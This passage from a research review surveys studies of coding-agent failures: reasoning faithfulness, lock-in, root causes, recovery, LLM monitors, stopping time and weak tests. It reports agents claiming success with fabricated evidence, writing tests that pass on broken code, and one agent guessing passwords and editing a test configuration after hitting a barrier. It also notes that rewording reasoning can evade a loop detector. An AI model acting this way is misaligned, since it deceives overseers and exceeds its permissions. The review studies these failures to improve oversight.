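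### Does the written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Researchers can test whether reasoning influences an action by replacing the reasoning and leaving everything else unchanged. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two small Qwen models worked with files that were either locked or unlocked. When a model received a history in which a file was locked, followed by reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases (Qwen3-8B) and 41 of 104 (Qwen3.5-9B). *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar test that combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. The model's preferred action matched the substituted reasoning in 68.9% of 396 cases.

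An agent's written reasoning often steers what it does next, but it can leave out some of the reasons for a decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work in which 2025 reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, and that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. Newer models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning, so the text may contain a shrinking part of the work.

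A stated hypothesis is useful to someone reading a log even if it is not the full reason for an edit. The reader can compare it with the code, as Wang and colleagues did, and a false hypothesis that matches a defect in the patch is a good lead on the defect's cause. There is stronger evidence that the hypothesis guided the edit if the agent also predicted a result, ran a check that could have contradicted it, and acted on the outcome, as Qwen3.8 roughly did with the version numbers. A hypothesis that first appears after the edit, with no check, may be a justification for a decision the model had already made.

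A missing hypothesis is much weaker evidence that an agent misunderstood a bug. An agent that writes nothing before changing `return value;` to `return value * 60;` may have understood the bug, and its next test run will show whether the edit worked. A failed run without a false claim may not involve a misunderstanding either. In 61 of the 188 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim directly linked to a defect. In one of these, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function that it had to move to a new file, but it deleted the function from the old file and never added it to the new one.

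## When does a failing run go wrong, and how do agents recover?

An agent can act on a false belief for many steps before any tool reports a problem. *Failure as a Process* (July 2026) tries to identify three points in each failed run: when it went wrong, when it became unrecoverable, and when the problem first became visible.

The researchers collected 3,843 completed runs on Terminal-Bench from seven models in three scaffolds, reusing published logs for about 71% of the data. To compare all 21 model-scaffold combinations on the same tasks, they kept only the 89 of 240 tasks that every combination had completed. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people finalised them. The results exclude runs that timed out or ended abnormally.

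### Three points in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The **decisive error** (*t*ₑᵣᵣ) is the error that determined the failure, judged afterwards from the whole log. It need not be the run's first error.
- **Lock-in** (*t*ₗₒ꜀ₖ) is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery.
- The **first visible sign** (*t*ₒᵦₛ) is the first output that reveals the problem. Some runs have none.

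In one run, GPT-5 worked in the Terminus 2 scaffold on a task that involved building a website inside a git repository (a folder whose history the tool git records). At step 2 the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed that it had worked. In fact the agent was still in the folder `/app`. By step 6, where the annotators placed lock-in, it was setting up a git branch there, and it then wrote every page of the site in the wrong place. At step 23 git finally reported `fatal: not a git repository`. The intervals are:

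- decisive error to lock-in (the recovery window): 6 − 2 = 4 steps
- lock-in to first visible sign: 23 − 6 = 17 steps
- decisive error to first visible sign: 23 − 2 = 21 steps

A successful `cd` also prints nothing, so the agent couldn't tell from the output at step 2 whether the command had worked. The command searched for a repository below the current folder. If it found none, it would have resolved to the current folder, and `cd` would have stayed there without reporting an error. Printing the current folder with `pwd` would have revealed the mistake in one step.

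At step 6, the agent ran two git commands, but the published log contains no output from either. Git normally reports the same fatal error for both when it runs outside a repository, so the scaffold may have failed to capture the message. The first sign visible in the log may therefore not be the first one the tools produced.

A run may still be recoverable after lock-in. *Failure as a Process* calls such runs "empirically unrecoverable", meaning only that nobody observed a recovery. At step 23, for example, the agent could presumably have copied the finished pages into the repository.

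### How early runs go wrong

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and had locked in by step 12. Among runs with a visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The gap between the first two medians is five steps, yet the median recovery window was only one step. Both figures can be right, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Three invented runs reproduce the published numbers:

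| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| **Median** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

The median error comes from run B and the median lock-in from run A, so subtracting one from the other mixes two runs. With means, the two calculations would agree. The same problem affects the statement in *Failure as a Process* that signs of failure emerge around ten steps after the decisive error. That figure comes from comparing two medians, 16 and 7, so it does not give the delay in a typical run.

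Even the correct median is unrepresentative, because only 17% of failed runs had a window of one or two steps between the decisive error and lock-in. In 39.1% the two fell on the same step, and in 43.9% the window was three steps or more. In 239 runs, about a fifth, the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

### Does a run fail at a single step?

All of these figures assume that a reader can find the step that decided a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that accompanied it by reading a finished log. Several studies define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would turn failure into success. Testing whether a step meets this definition requires restoring the run to that point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

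Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, came close to doing this for coding agents. They restored failed runs at many different steps, let the agent continue repeatedly from each, and measured how often it succeeded:

*V*(*t*) = the probability of success when the agent continues from step *t* with its remaining steps

Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if one drop accounts for at least half of the total decline in the agent's chance of success, and "erosion" otherwise. Suppose an agent solves a task in 50% of attempts, and in one failed run its chance of success is 45% after step 5 and 10% after step 6. Step 6 accounts for 35 of the 50 points lost, or 70%, so this failure is a cliff. Shen and colleagues also measured a point of no return, the first step from which they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success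 was below 15%. For example, if 24 continuations from a step all fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is about 10%, which is below that threshold.

They built these curves for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved in some attempts but not others. Only 17 were cliffs. The other 30 were erosions, in which the agent lost its chance of success over several steps, so picking a single "decisive error" would be partly arbitrary. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions.

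The finding that failing runs go wrong early was better supported. The largest drop in success rate came 28% of the way through the median run, close to the Terminal-Bench result of step 7 of 27. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The steps where it happened were usually unremarkable, and 81% of them only read something. On the task matplotlib-25960, a file search at step 6 led the agent to focus on the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 continuations to 0 in 32.

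People reading the logs mostly missed these drops. Shen and colleagues asked a software engineer to mark the first mistake in 30 of the failed runs. The engineer marked one in 23 of them:

| Position of the engineer's label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 2 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |

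Unlike the engineer, the annotators of *Failure as a Process* knew which runs had failed and had a draft to work from. One person's labels on bug-fixing runs cannot show how accurate the Terminal-Bench labels are, but they do show that annotators can agree closely and still all choose the step where a mistake becomes visible in the log instead of the step where the agent lost its chance to succeed. Agreement was high in *Failure as a Process*, which reports a kappa of at least 0.94 for its three time points. If its annotators chose the visible mistake, the true onset may be even earlier than step 7.

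### Why decisive errors happen

*Failure as a Process* sorts the causes of decisive errors into three groups. In epistemic errors, the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have obtained it, but did not use it properly.

| Group | Cause | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acts on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
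| | Output misreading | Misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | Acts before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable plan but fails to carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Meets an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
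| | Other | Fits none of the above | 0.6% |

*Failure as a Process* illustrates a false premise with a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-swe-agent. The task required a shared folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rules. The agent began with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.

| Step | Agent's reasoning, shortened | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creating the folder needs administrator rights. | `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared` | `sudo: not found` |
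| 2 | I seem to lack those rights, so I will try without `sudo`. | `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` | `sudo: not found` |
| 3 | I lack permission to create `/srv/shared`, so I will use `/tmp`. | `mkdir -p /tmp/srv/shared && sudo groupadd research …` | `sudo: not found` |

The message means that the `sudo` program is not installed, not that the agent lacks permission. A shell runs the command after `&&` only if the command before it succeeded, so the `sudo` error at step 2 shows that `mkdir` had already created the folder. The agent nevertheless decided that it could not write to `/srv` or `/tmp`, and spent steps 5 to 10 building the folder in its home directory. Its final check listed the administrator account, root, as the owner and gave a path under `/root`, so the agent had probably had administrator rights all along.

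The researchers conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they are incapable of solving the task. That conclusion depends heavily on how they separated the groups. Most people would call a system administrator less competent if they misread error messages or didn't know when to check an assumption. If competence includes using information well, the first two groups merge and account for about 90% of the failures.

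The individual causes overlap too. The `sudo` case is a false premise, but it would also fit "output misreading", or "knowledge gap" if the model did not know how `&&` works. In the git case, the agent assumed that it was in the repository, read an empty output as success, and acted without a basic check, which matches three of the five epistemic causes. The annotators agreed well on root causes (a kappa of 0.83), but they could do so even if the categories did not describe different weaknesses in the models.

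Hindsight also makes root causes look more obvious than they were. At step 2, the folder was one of many things the agent could have checked, and the missing `pwd` stands out only to someone who knows that the wrong folder made the run fail. Agents constantly make assumptions without checking them, and most do no damage, like the false claims that Wang and colleagues found in nearly all successful runs. *Failure as a Process* gives root causes only for failed runs, so it doesn't show how much more common unchecked assumptions were in failed runs than in successful ones.

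Faulty tasks could also lead annotators to blame agents for too many failures. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, for problems such as limits too tight for a valid solution and instructions that did not match the tests. *Failure as a Process* uses a different selection of 89 tasks, but if any of them are faulty, an annotator looking for the agent's decisive error would probably still find one.

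The split is still useful for deciding what to change. A scaffold that always displays the current folder and user account might have prevented both failures without changing the model, but it would do little for an agent that lacks knowledge of how access rules work.

### How agents recover, and what they do when they don't

Agents made at least one error in 71% of the successful runs and recovered from it, so making an error does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The undeclared name in the invented `parse_duration` run was such an error.

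Successful and failed runs also received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). The difference was in the response. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. (The 92% presumably refers to runs that had a signal, since only 74% did.)

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond at any point until it stops. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the median lock-in (step 12) came before the median first visible sign of the failure (step 16). In the git case, the message appeared 17 steps after lock-in, too late for a response to count. The comparison also pools all tasks, and the right response may be less obvious on harder ones. So the figures support the advice to take error messages seriously, but they overstate how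 much more attentive the successful agents were.

Recovery took a median of five steps in successful runs, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12. *Failure as a Process* recommends capping recovery attempts at the typical length of successful ones. A cap of five steps would be too strict, because up to half of the successful recoveries took longer. Failed attempts are long partly because they end only when the agent gives up or the run reaches its limit.

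After lock-in, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of failed runs. The table gives the main activity in the remaining steps. "Wasted steps" are all steps after lock-in, across all failed runs.

| Main activity after lock-in | Failed runs | Wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
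| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most resources when repairing the wrong problem. They had detected a failure but kept trying plausible fixes for the wrong cause. Agents can also break a correct patch by continuing to edit it. In *Termination Lag* (2026), 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one.

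Fabrication was more common than the last row shows, because the table lists each run under only one activity. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed a result and backed it with false evidence. In 84% of these runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was at lock-in. *Failure as a Process* infers that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it.

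Some runs may instead have locked in because the agent fabricated a result. An agent that invents a result usually stops trying to produce a real one, and annotators place lock-in where attempts at correct recovery end. In the remaining 16% of cases, the fabrication came before lock-in, so it could have contributed to the failure. To tell whether fabrication caused a failure, researchers would have to restart the run just before the fabrication and see how often the agent still solved the task.

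### Detecting failure during the run

If runs go wrong early and continue for a long time, a second model monitoring the log could save many steps. *Failure as a Process* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 such beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time (its precision). But it found few of the runs that had locked in (its recall), and the result depended on what it knew about the task:

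| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with its main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Environment | 38% | 42% |

Environment failures tend to produce easily recognised error messages. A monitor can hardly detect an ignored requirement unless it is given that requirement, which explains the jump from 3% to 22%.

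The monitor gave almost no advance warning. It flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero steps. This is partly because the researchers asked it whether lock-in had already happened, not whether it was likely. Lock-in also depends on what the agent does next. At step 6 of the git run, a reader could have noticed that the agent was in the wrong folder but could not have known that it would stay there. Early prediction has worked poorly in other studies too. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on the same task and found that the early parts of the logs barely distinguished successes from failures.

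The 82% precision was measured on a test in which half of the runs had failed, so it would not apply directly to everyday use. A more reliable agent would fail less often, and a larger share of the alarms would then be false.

Newer models did much better as supervisors in an easier setting. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five of them in the simulated back office of an online shop. The supervisor saw the run so far before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and could replace one action per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs that were heading for failure and in 2 of 25 that were heading for success. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis continued each run five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's own action. The replacements raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points.

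These supervisors had advantages that the Terminal-Bench monitor lacked. The simulation signalled when an important action was coming, and the failing runs were ones the agent kept failing and almost never rescued on its own. A coding agent's largest loss often comes at an ordinary read or search, with no such signal beforehand.

A model that was good at explaining failures was not necessarily good at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the same 62 failed runs in full, knowing they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised the agent live, the gain was 30.6 points, the lowest of the five. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake.

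### Scaffolds and the age of the models

Each cell below gives the pass rate in *Failure as a Process*, followed by the share of failed runs with an epistemic cause, both as percentages.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 / 49 | 45 / 51 | 39 / 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 / 64 | 35 / 57 | 40 / 80 |
| Devstral 2 | 36 / 59 | 31 / 52 | 41 / 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 58 | 35 / 64 | 43 / 64 |
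| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33 / 62 | 31 / 51 | 33 / 59 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 29 / 60 | 31 / 44 | 29 / 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 / 57 | 30 / 62 | 40 / 58 |

Changing only the scaffold raised Gemini's pass rate from 19% to 40%. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each combination has only about 85 runs. Epistemic errors were the largest group of failures in every combination and made up at least half of all failures in all but two.

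All seven models date from 2025, and their pass rates of 19–45% are far below current ones. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% on 1 October 2026, in the same scaffold in which Claude Sonnet 4 had passed 40%. The tasks differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of progress. But a current model would probably avoid many of the failures behind the root-cause percentages. Current models fail mainly on harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.77% on the Vals AI list but only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where the balance between missing knowledge and unchecked assumptions as causes of failure could be quite different.

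## Do agents stop at the right time?

In the invented `parse_duration` run, the agent that corrected the code had the right patch after step 6. It ran the tests at step 7 and stopped at step 8. Unless a run reaches a limit on steps or time, the agent decides when it ends, and it has to decide without seeing the hidden tests. There are four possible endings, and each needs different evidence:

| Ending | What a reader needs to identify it |
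|---|---|
| The agent stops with correct work | Hidden tests on the final patch |
| The agent stops too early, with incorrect work and time left | Hidden tests, unless the agent itself lists what still fails |
| The agent continues after the work is correct | Hidden tests on every version of the patch during the run |
| The agent continues when success is impossible | Often the log alone, if the tools' output shows an obstacle that the agent cannot remove |

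An agent that keeps working on a correct patch usually still submits a correct one, so stopping late can produce the same result as stopping on time. Hidden tests also can't distinguish an impossible task from one that was merely too hard for the agent, because the final patch fails them in both cases.

### Continuing after the fix

In *Termination Lag* (November 2026), Cim, Topcu and Kandemir measured how long agents keep working after their patch is correct. A program between the agent and the model saved the patch after every step, while the agent waited for the model's next reply. After the run, the researchers ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch. The agent never received the results, so the measurement could not affect its decisions.

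Let *S* be the step at which the agent stops and *F* the first step whose patch passes the hidden tests. The termination lag (TL) and normalised termination lag (NTL) are:

TL = *S* − *F*

NTL = (*S* − *F*) / *S*

If a run lasts 40 steps and the first correct patch appears at step 25, the lag is 15 steps, or 37.5% of the run. In the `parse_duration` run, the lag is two of eight steps, or 25%.

Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first source edit was already correct in 38–82%, depending on the model and benchmark. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the highest share, 82% on SWE-bench Verified, but it resolved only 43.8% of the tasks, so its first edit was correct in about 36% of all its runs.

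The table gives medians for successful runs in the OpenHands scaffold. (The first figure for GPT-6 Luna also includes runs that later broke a correct patch.)

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Lag (steps) | Normalised lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
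| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |

Haiku took fewer extra steps than Qwen3-Coder on Verified but had a much larger normalised lag, because it found the fix at step 9 and Qwen3-Coder found it at step 30. The normalised figure can therefore make an agent look wasteful for solving a task quickly. Laguna's lag is long by either measure.

After the fix, agents spent 48–63% of their steps on verification, such as running tests or building the project, and another 15–29% on reading and searching. Further source edits made up only 2–6% of these steps, except for the model Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, where they made up 19%.

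Those edits could still break a correct patch. Among runs that reached one, the agent kept it correct to the end in 61–96%, broke and repaired it in 3–31%, and left it broken in 1–8%. Some of the runs in *Coherence Collapse* also ended with a broken patch. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Laguna resolved 48.0% of the tasks and left the patch broken in 8% of the runs that had reached a correct one. Stopping at the first correct patch would have raised its resolve rate to about 52%.

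### Is the extra checking wasted?

An agent has no confirmation at step *F* that its patch will pass. In the `parse_duration` run, the test at step 7 counts toward the lag, but it also showed that the edit had worked. An agent that skipped such tests would have a shorter lag but submit more wrong patches.

*Termination Lag* treats the lag as an upper bound on what better stopping could save, because only someone with the hidden tests could stop every run at step *F*. A practical stopping rule has to rely on the evidence available during the run, so the paper accepts that some verification is necessary.

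Experiments with prompts give some idea of which checks are worth making. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) changed only the wording of the user's request. Wording that demanded certainty added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the agent had succeeded, without raising the success rate. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed.

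Prompts that encouraged agents to stop early did no measurable harm on clearly specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, three of five runs with such a prompt failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five with the ordinary prompt. The agents had not read a requirements file in the repository. Five runs per prompt are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the case illustrates why reading an unopened requirements file is a more useful check than rerunning a passing test suite on unchanged code, which rarely reveals a mistake.

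A short termination lag can also be luck. Sahoo and colleagues examined 122 successful runs that they call "lucky passes" and found 19 in which the agent reached a fix within eight steps and never verified it. These runs would score very well on this measure.

*EET* (2026) tests a rule that an agent could use in practice to decide whether to stop. The rule compares the current state of a run with experience from earlier runs. *EET* cut costs by 19–55%, depending on the agent, and lowered the resolve rate by at most 0.2%. The average saving was 31.8%, but on average only 11.3% of tasks ended early. Either those tasks were unusually expensive, or part of the saving came from something other than early stopping.

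### Stopping too early

On longer tasks, many agents stop when their work is still wrong and they have plenty of time left. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests. The agent had two to four hours for each request and built on its own earlier code.

Only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed request used 24–37% of its time. Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports to see how the agents explained stopping. For the failed requests, they found:

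| Final report | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| Says the work is complete and names no problem | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Readers can identify the 26% from the log alone. In these cases, the agents stopped with a median of 66 minutes left and a list of things to fix. The 52% look like successes until someone runs the hidden tests.

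Sometimes the log shows that the agent saw a sign of the problem and dismissed it. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code also returned NaN, and stopped with more than three hours left.

Unused time does not prove that more work would have helped. When a model passed a request in some sessions and failed it in others, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long (the median ratio was 1.05). Zeng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their runs whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom use up the budget they have. "Too early" here means that the agent stopped with time remaining and its work still wrong, whether or not it was close to a solution.

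Agents can also wrongly conclude that a task is impossible. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 projects with limits of 2 to 10 hours. It lists "self-reported infeasibility" among the common causes of failure, along with premature termination and poor checking. Every task had a human-written solution that passed the tests, so none was impossible in principle. But experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, so an agent may have had good reason to doubt that it could finish within the limit.

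### Continuing when success is impossible

To study the opposite mistake, researchers need tasks that an agent cannot complete. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, by introducing faults into the environments of 102 solvable Python repair tasks. It has six persistent barriers that require outside help, such as a read-only disk or source files that only the administrator can change. It also has two temporary faults, a git command that fails once and a sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works) that rejects two calls and then recovers. The remaining conditions block testing but not editing, or give the agent a bug that is already fixed.

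Each persistent barrier has a written rule for when the agent has seen enough to know that it needs help, and *t** is the step at which a run first meets that rule. For protected source files, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. For a lost sandbox, it must have received three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this barrier produces two.

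These rules separate two mistakes:

- **Premature handoff** means stopping before *t** when the barrier is persistent, or before retrying when the fault is temporary.
- **Over-persistence** means continuing with fruitless calls after *t** when the barrier is persistent.

Each run had a limit of 80 steps. The agent could end the run at any time by submitting its work as unverified with an explanation. In a second version of the experiment, it also had a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it. The table covers the six persistent barriers, except for the second column, which gives success on the same tasks without any fault.

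| Model | Tasks solved without a fault | Calls after *t** (mean) | Runs that hit a limit | Same, with the help tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |
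| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Without the help tool, 98.6% of runs found the evidence (reached *t**), at about step 7.5 on average, but a third of all runs still continued to the limit. Chen and colleagues call this the evidence-action gap. It does not simply follow coding ability, since the two Qwen models solved the fewest ordinary tasks but almost never hit the limit. They tended to submit their work as unverified and stop.

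Persistence sometimes led to unsafe behaviour as well as wasted steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests, mostly password guesses, in 18% of its runs. On one task in the `sqlparse` library, it reached *t** at step 13, tried to guess passwords at step 69 and inserted replacement code into a test configuration file at step 74. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected under a persistent barrier came after *t**. This is partly because most runs had few steps before *t** and dozens after it.

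Unsafe requests after *t** occurred in 3.89% of runs without the help tool and 0.68% of runs with it. The tool came with instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the tool or the instructions caused the reduction.

The help tool also caused some premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed for two calls, agents asked for help in 10 of 816 runs without having written any fix, and all ten runs failed. Nine were by GPT-5.6 Terra, which was otherwise among the best at stopping at the right time. A score that only rewarded early stopping would not have penalised these handoffs.

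Chen and colleagues set *t** by rule. It does not prove that nothing else could work, and they do not assume that every later call is wasted. It is still firmer than lock-in in *Failure as a Process*, because it depends on what the agent had already seen rather than on what happened later. Most failed repairs have no equivalent of *t**, because no tool reports that an agent's explanation of a bug is wrong.

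### How scaffolds detect repetition

A scaffold can stop some unproductive runs by looking for repeated actions. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes how the open-source agent OPENDEV does this:

1. Before each tool call, the scaffold turns the tool's name and arguments into a fingerprint, a short code that is the same for identical calls and almost certainly different for others.
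2. It keeps the fingerprints of the last 20 calls.
3. If one appears three times, it skips the call and warns the model.
4. If the same call comes back after the warning, it pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

Bui added the detector after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. The pause matters because a model can continue after a warning but not while the scaffold has stopped it.

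Since the fingerprint leaves out the result, it can flag normal work. An agent that runs `make test` after each of three edits makes three identical calls on three different versions of the code. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids this by counting a repeated call as a loop only if it also returns the same result. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* likewise looks for the same action and result at least four times, but it also looks for an action that produces errors at least three times and for two action-result pairs that keep alternating. It includes the agent's written reasoning when it compares actions, so an agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical command may avoid detection.

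There is little evidence on how much such detectors help. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that prompts the model to change its approach when it repeats a failing command or keeps rereading files without editing. With a small context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), a Qwen3.6 model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. But the scaffold also shortened old tool output and corrected some commands, and Lewis did not test the detector separately.

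A larger problem is that an agent can be stuck without repeating itself. In ImpasseBench runs where the sandbox was permanently lost, Kimi K2.5 averaged 70.6 calls after *t** and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.0. Exact repeats made up 79.3% of Kimi's calls but 5.9% of Haiku's. A fingerprint detector would easily catch Kimi but miss most of Haiku's calls, although both agents were equally stuck.

The same can happen with a wrong explanation of a bug. Suppose the agent in the `parse_duration` run believes that the tests are using an old build. It might run `make clean`, delete the build folder, update the timestamp on `duration.c` and force a full rebuild. The function still returns 90 after all four actions, which have different fingerprints but come from the same wrong idea.

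Some detectors therefore look for similar steps instead of identical ones. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) compares sequences of three, five or eight actions and flags a loop when recent sequences are similar enough. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags consecutive passages of reasoning whose text overlaps by more than 75%. That could catch an agent that restates one plan while varying its commands, but not one that also rewords the plan. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a loop as repeated intent without progress, so detecting one requires judging meaning, for example with a language model.

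Chen and colleagues tested another approach, a monitor that collects evidence of an obstacle. If the log contains a refused edit, the file's ownership and a refused permission change, all for the same file, the monitor combines them in a reminder to the model. The test used Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the help tool was available both with and without the monitor. Under persistent barriers, the monitor raised requests for help from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. After a request, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor works because a blocked file produces recognisable error messages, whereas an agent that keeps rebuilding a program to fix a missing multiplication sees only successful builds and the same failing test.

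## Is the work done when the agent says it is?

Most runs end with the agent reporting that the work is complete, usually after running a test. A pass on that test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same agent wrote the code, chose the test and decided what the right answer was.

Suppose a user later asks the agent to make `parse_duration` accept hours, and the agent wrongly assumes the function should ignore fractions. It writes code that turns `"1.5h"` into 3600 seconds, then a test that expects 3600. The test passes because the agent based both the code and the test on the same misunderstanding. The log contains no error message, so the agent has no reason to reconsider.

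### Tests that pass on broken code

A test can also pass because it checks too little. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such tests by breaking the code they are meant to check. An agent writes tests for an existing feature. The benchmark runs them on the working code, then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. Good tests pass on the working code and fail on the stub.

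In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for `handle_mail_rule`, a function that processes e-mail in the document manager paperless-ngx. The test used a mailbox whose messages had all been seen before. It checked that the function returned 0, a call counter stayed at 0 and two messages remained in the mailbox. All three assertions still held when the benchmark replaced the function body with `return 0`. The test could catch a version that wrongly processed old messages, but not one that processed no messages at all. The reference tests used cases where the function has to change something, such as deleting two of the three messages in a mailbox.

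In the failed submissions of the top models, which date from spring 2026 or earlier, Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found tests that covered many cases but had assertions too weak to fail on the broken code.

Tests written by a project's developers can have the same gap. Gao describes a run on django-13516, where the task was to fix a `flush` method, which should send waiting output immediately. Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the `write` method so that every write also flushed, but left `flush` ineffective. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and checks whether any flush occurred. The writes had already caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush`, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

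The run was one of 118 in Gao's study, which covered 31 tasks and two small models. The published counts add up to 33 runs in which the agent claimed a fix and passed both selected tests. In one group of tasks, all five such fixes also passed extra checks that Gao had prepared in advance, but in another, four such fixes failed the project's broader tests. Gao warns that the groups were not designed to estimate how common such failures are.

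### Twenty requests in a row

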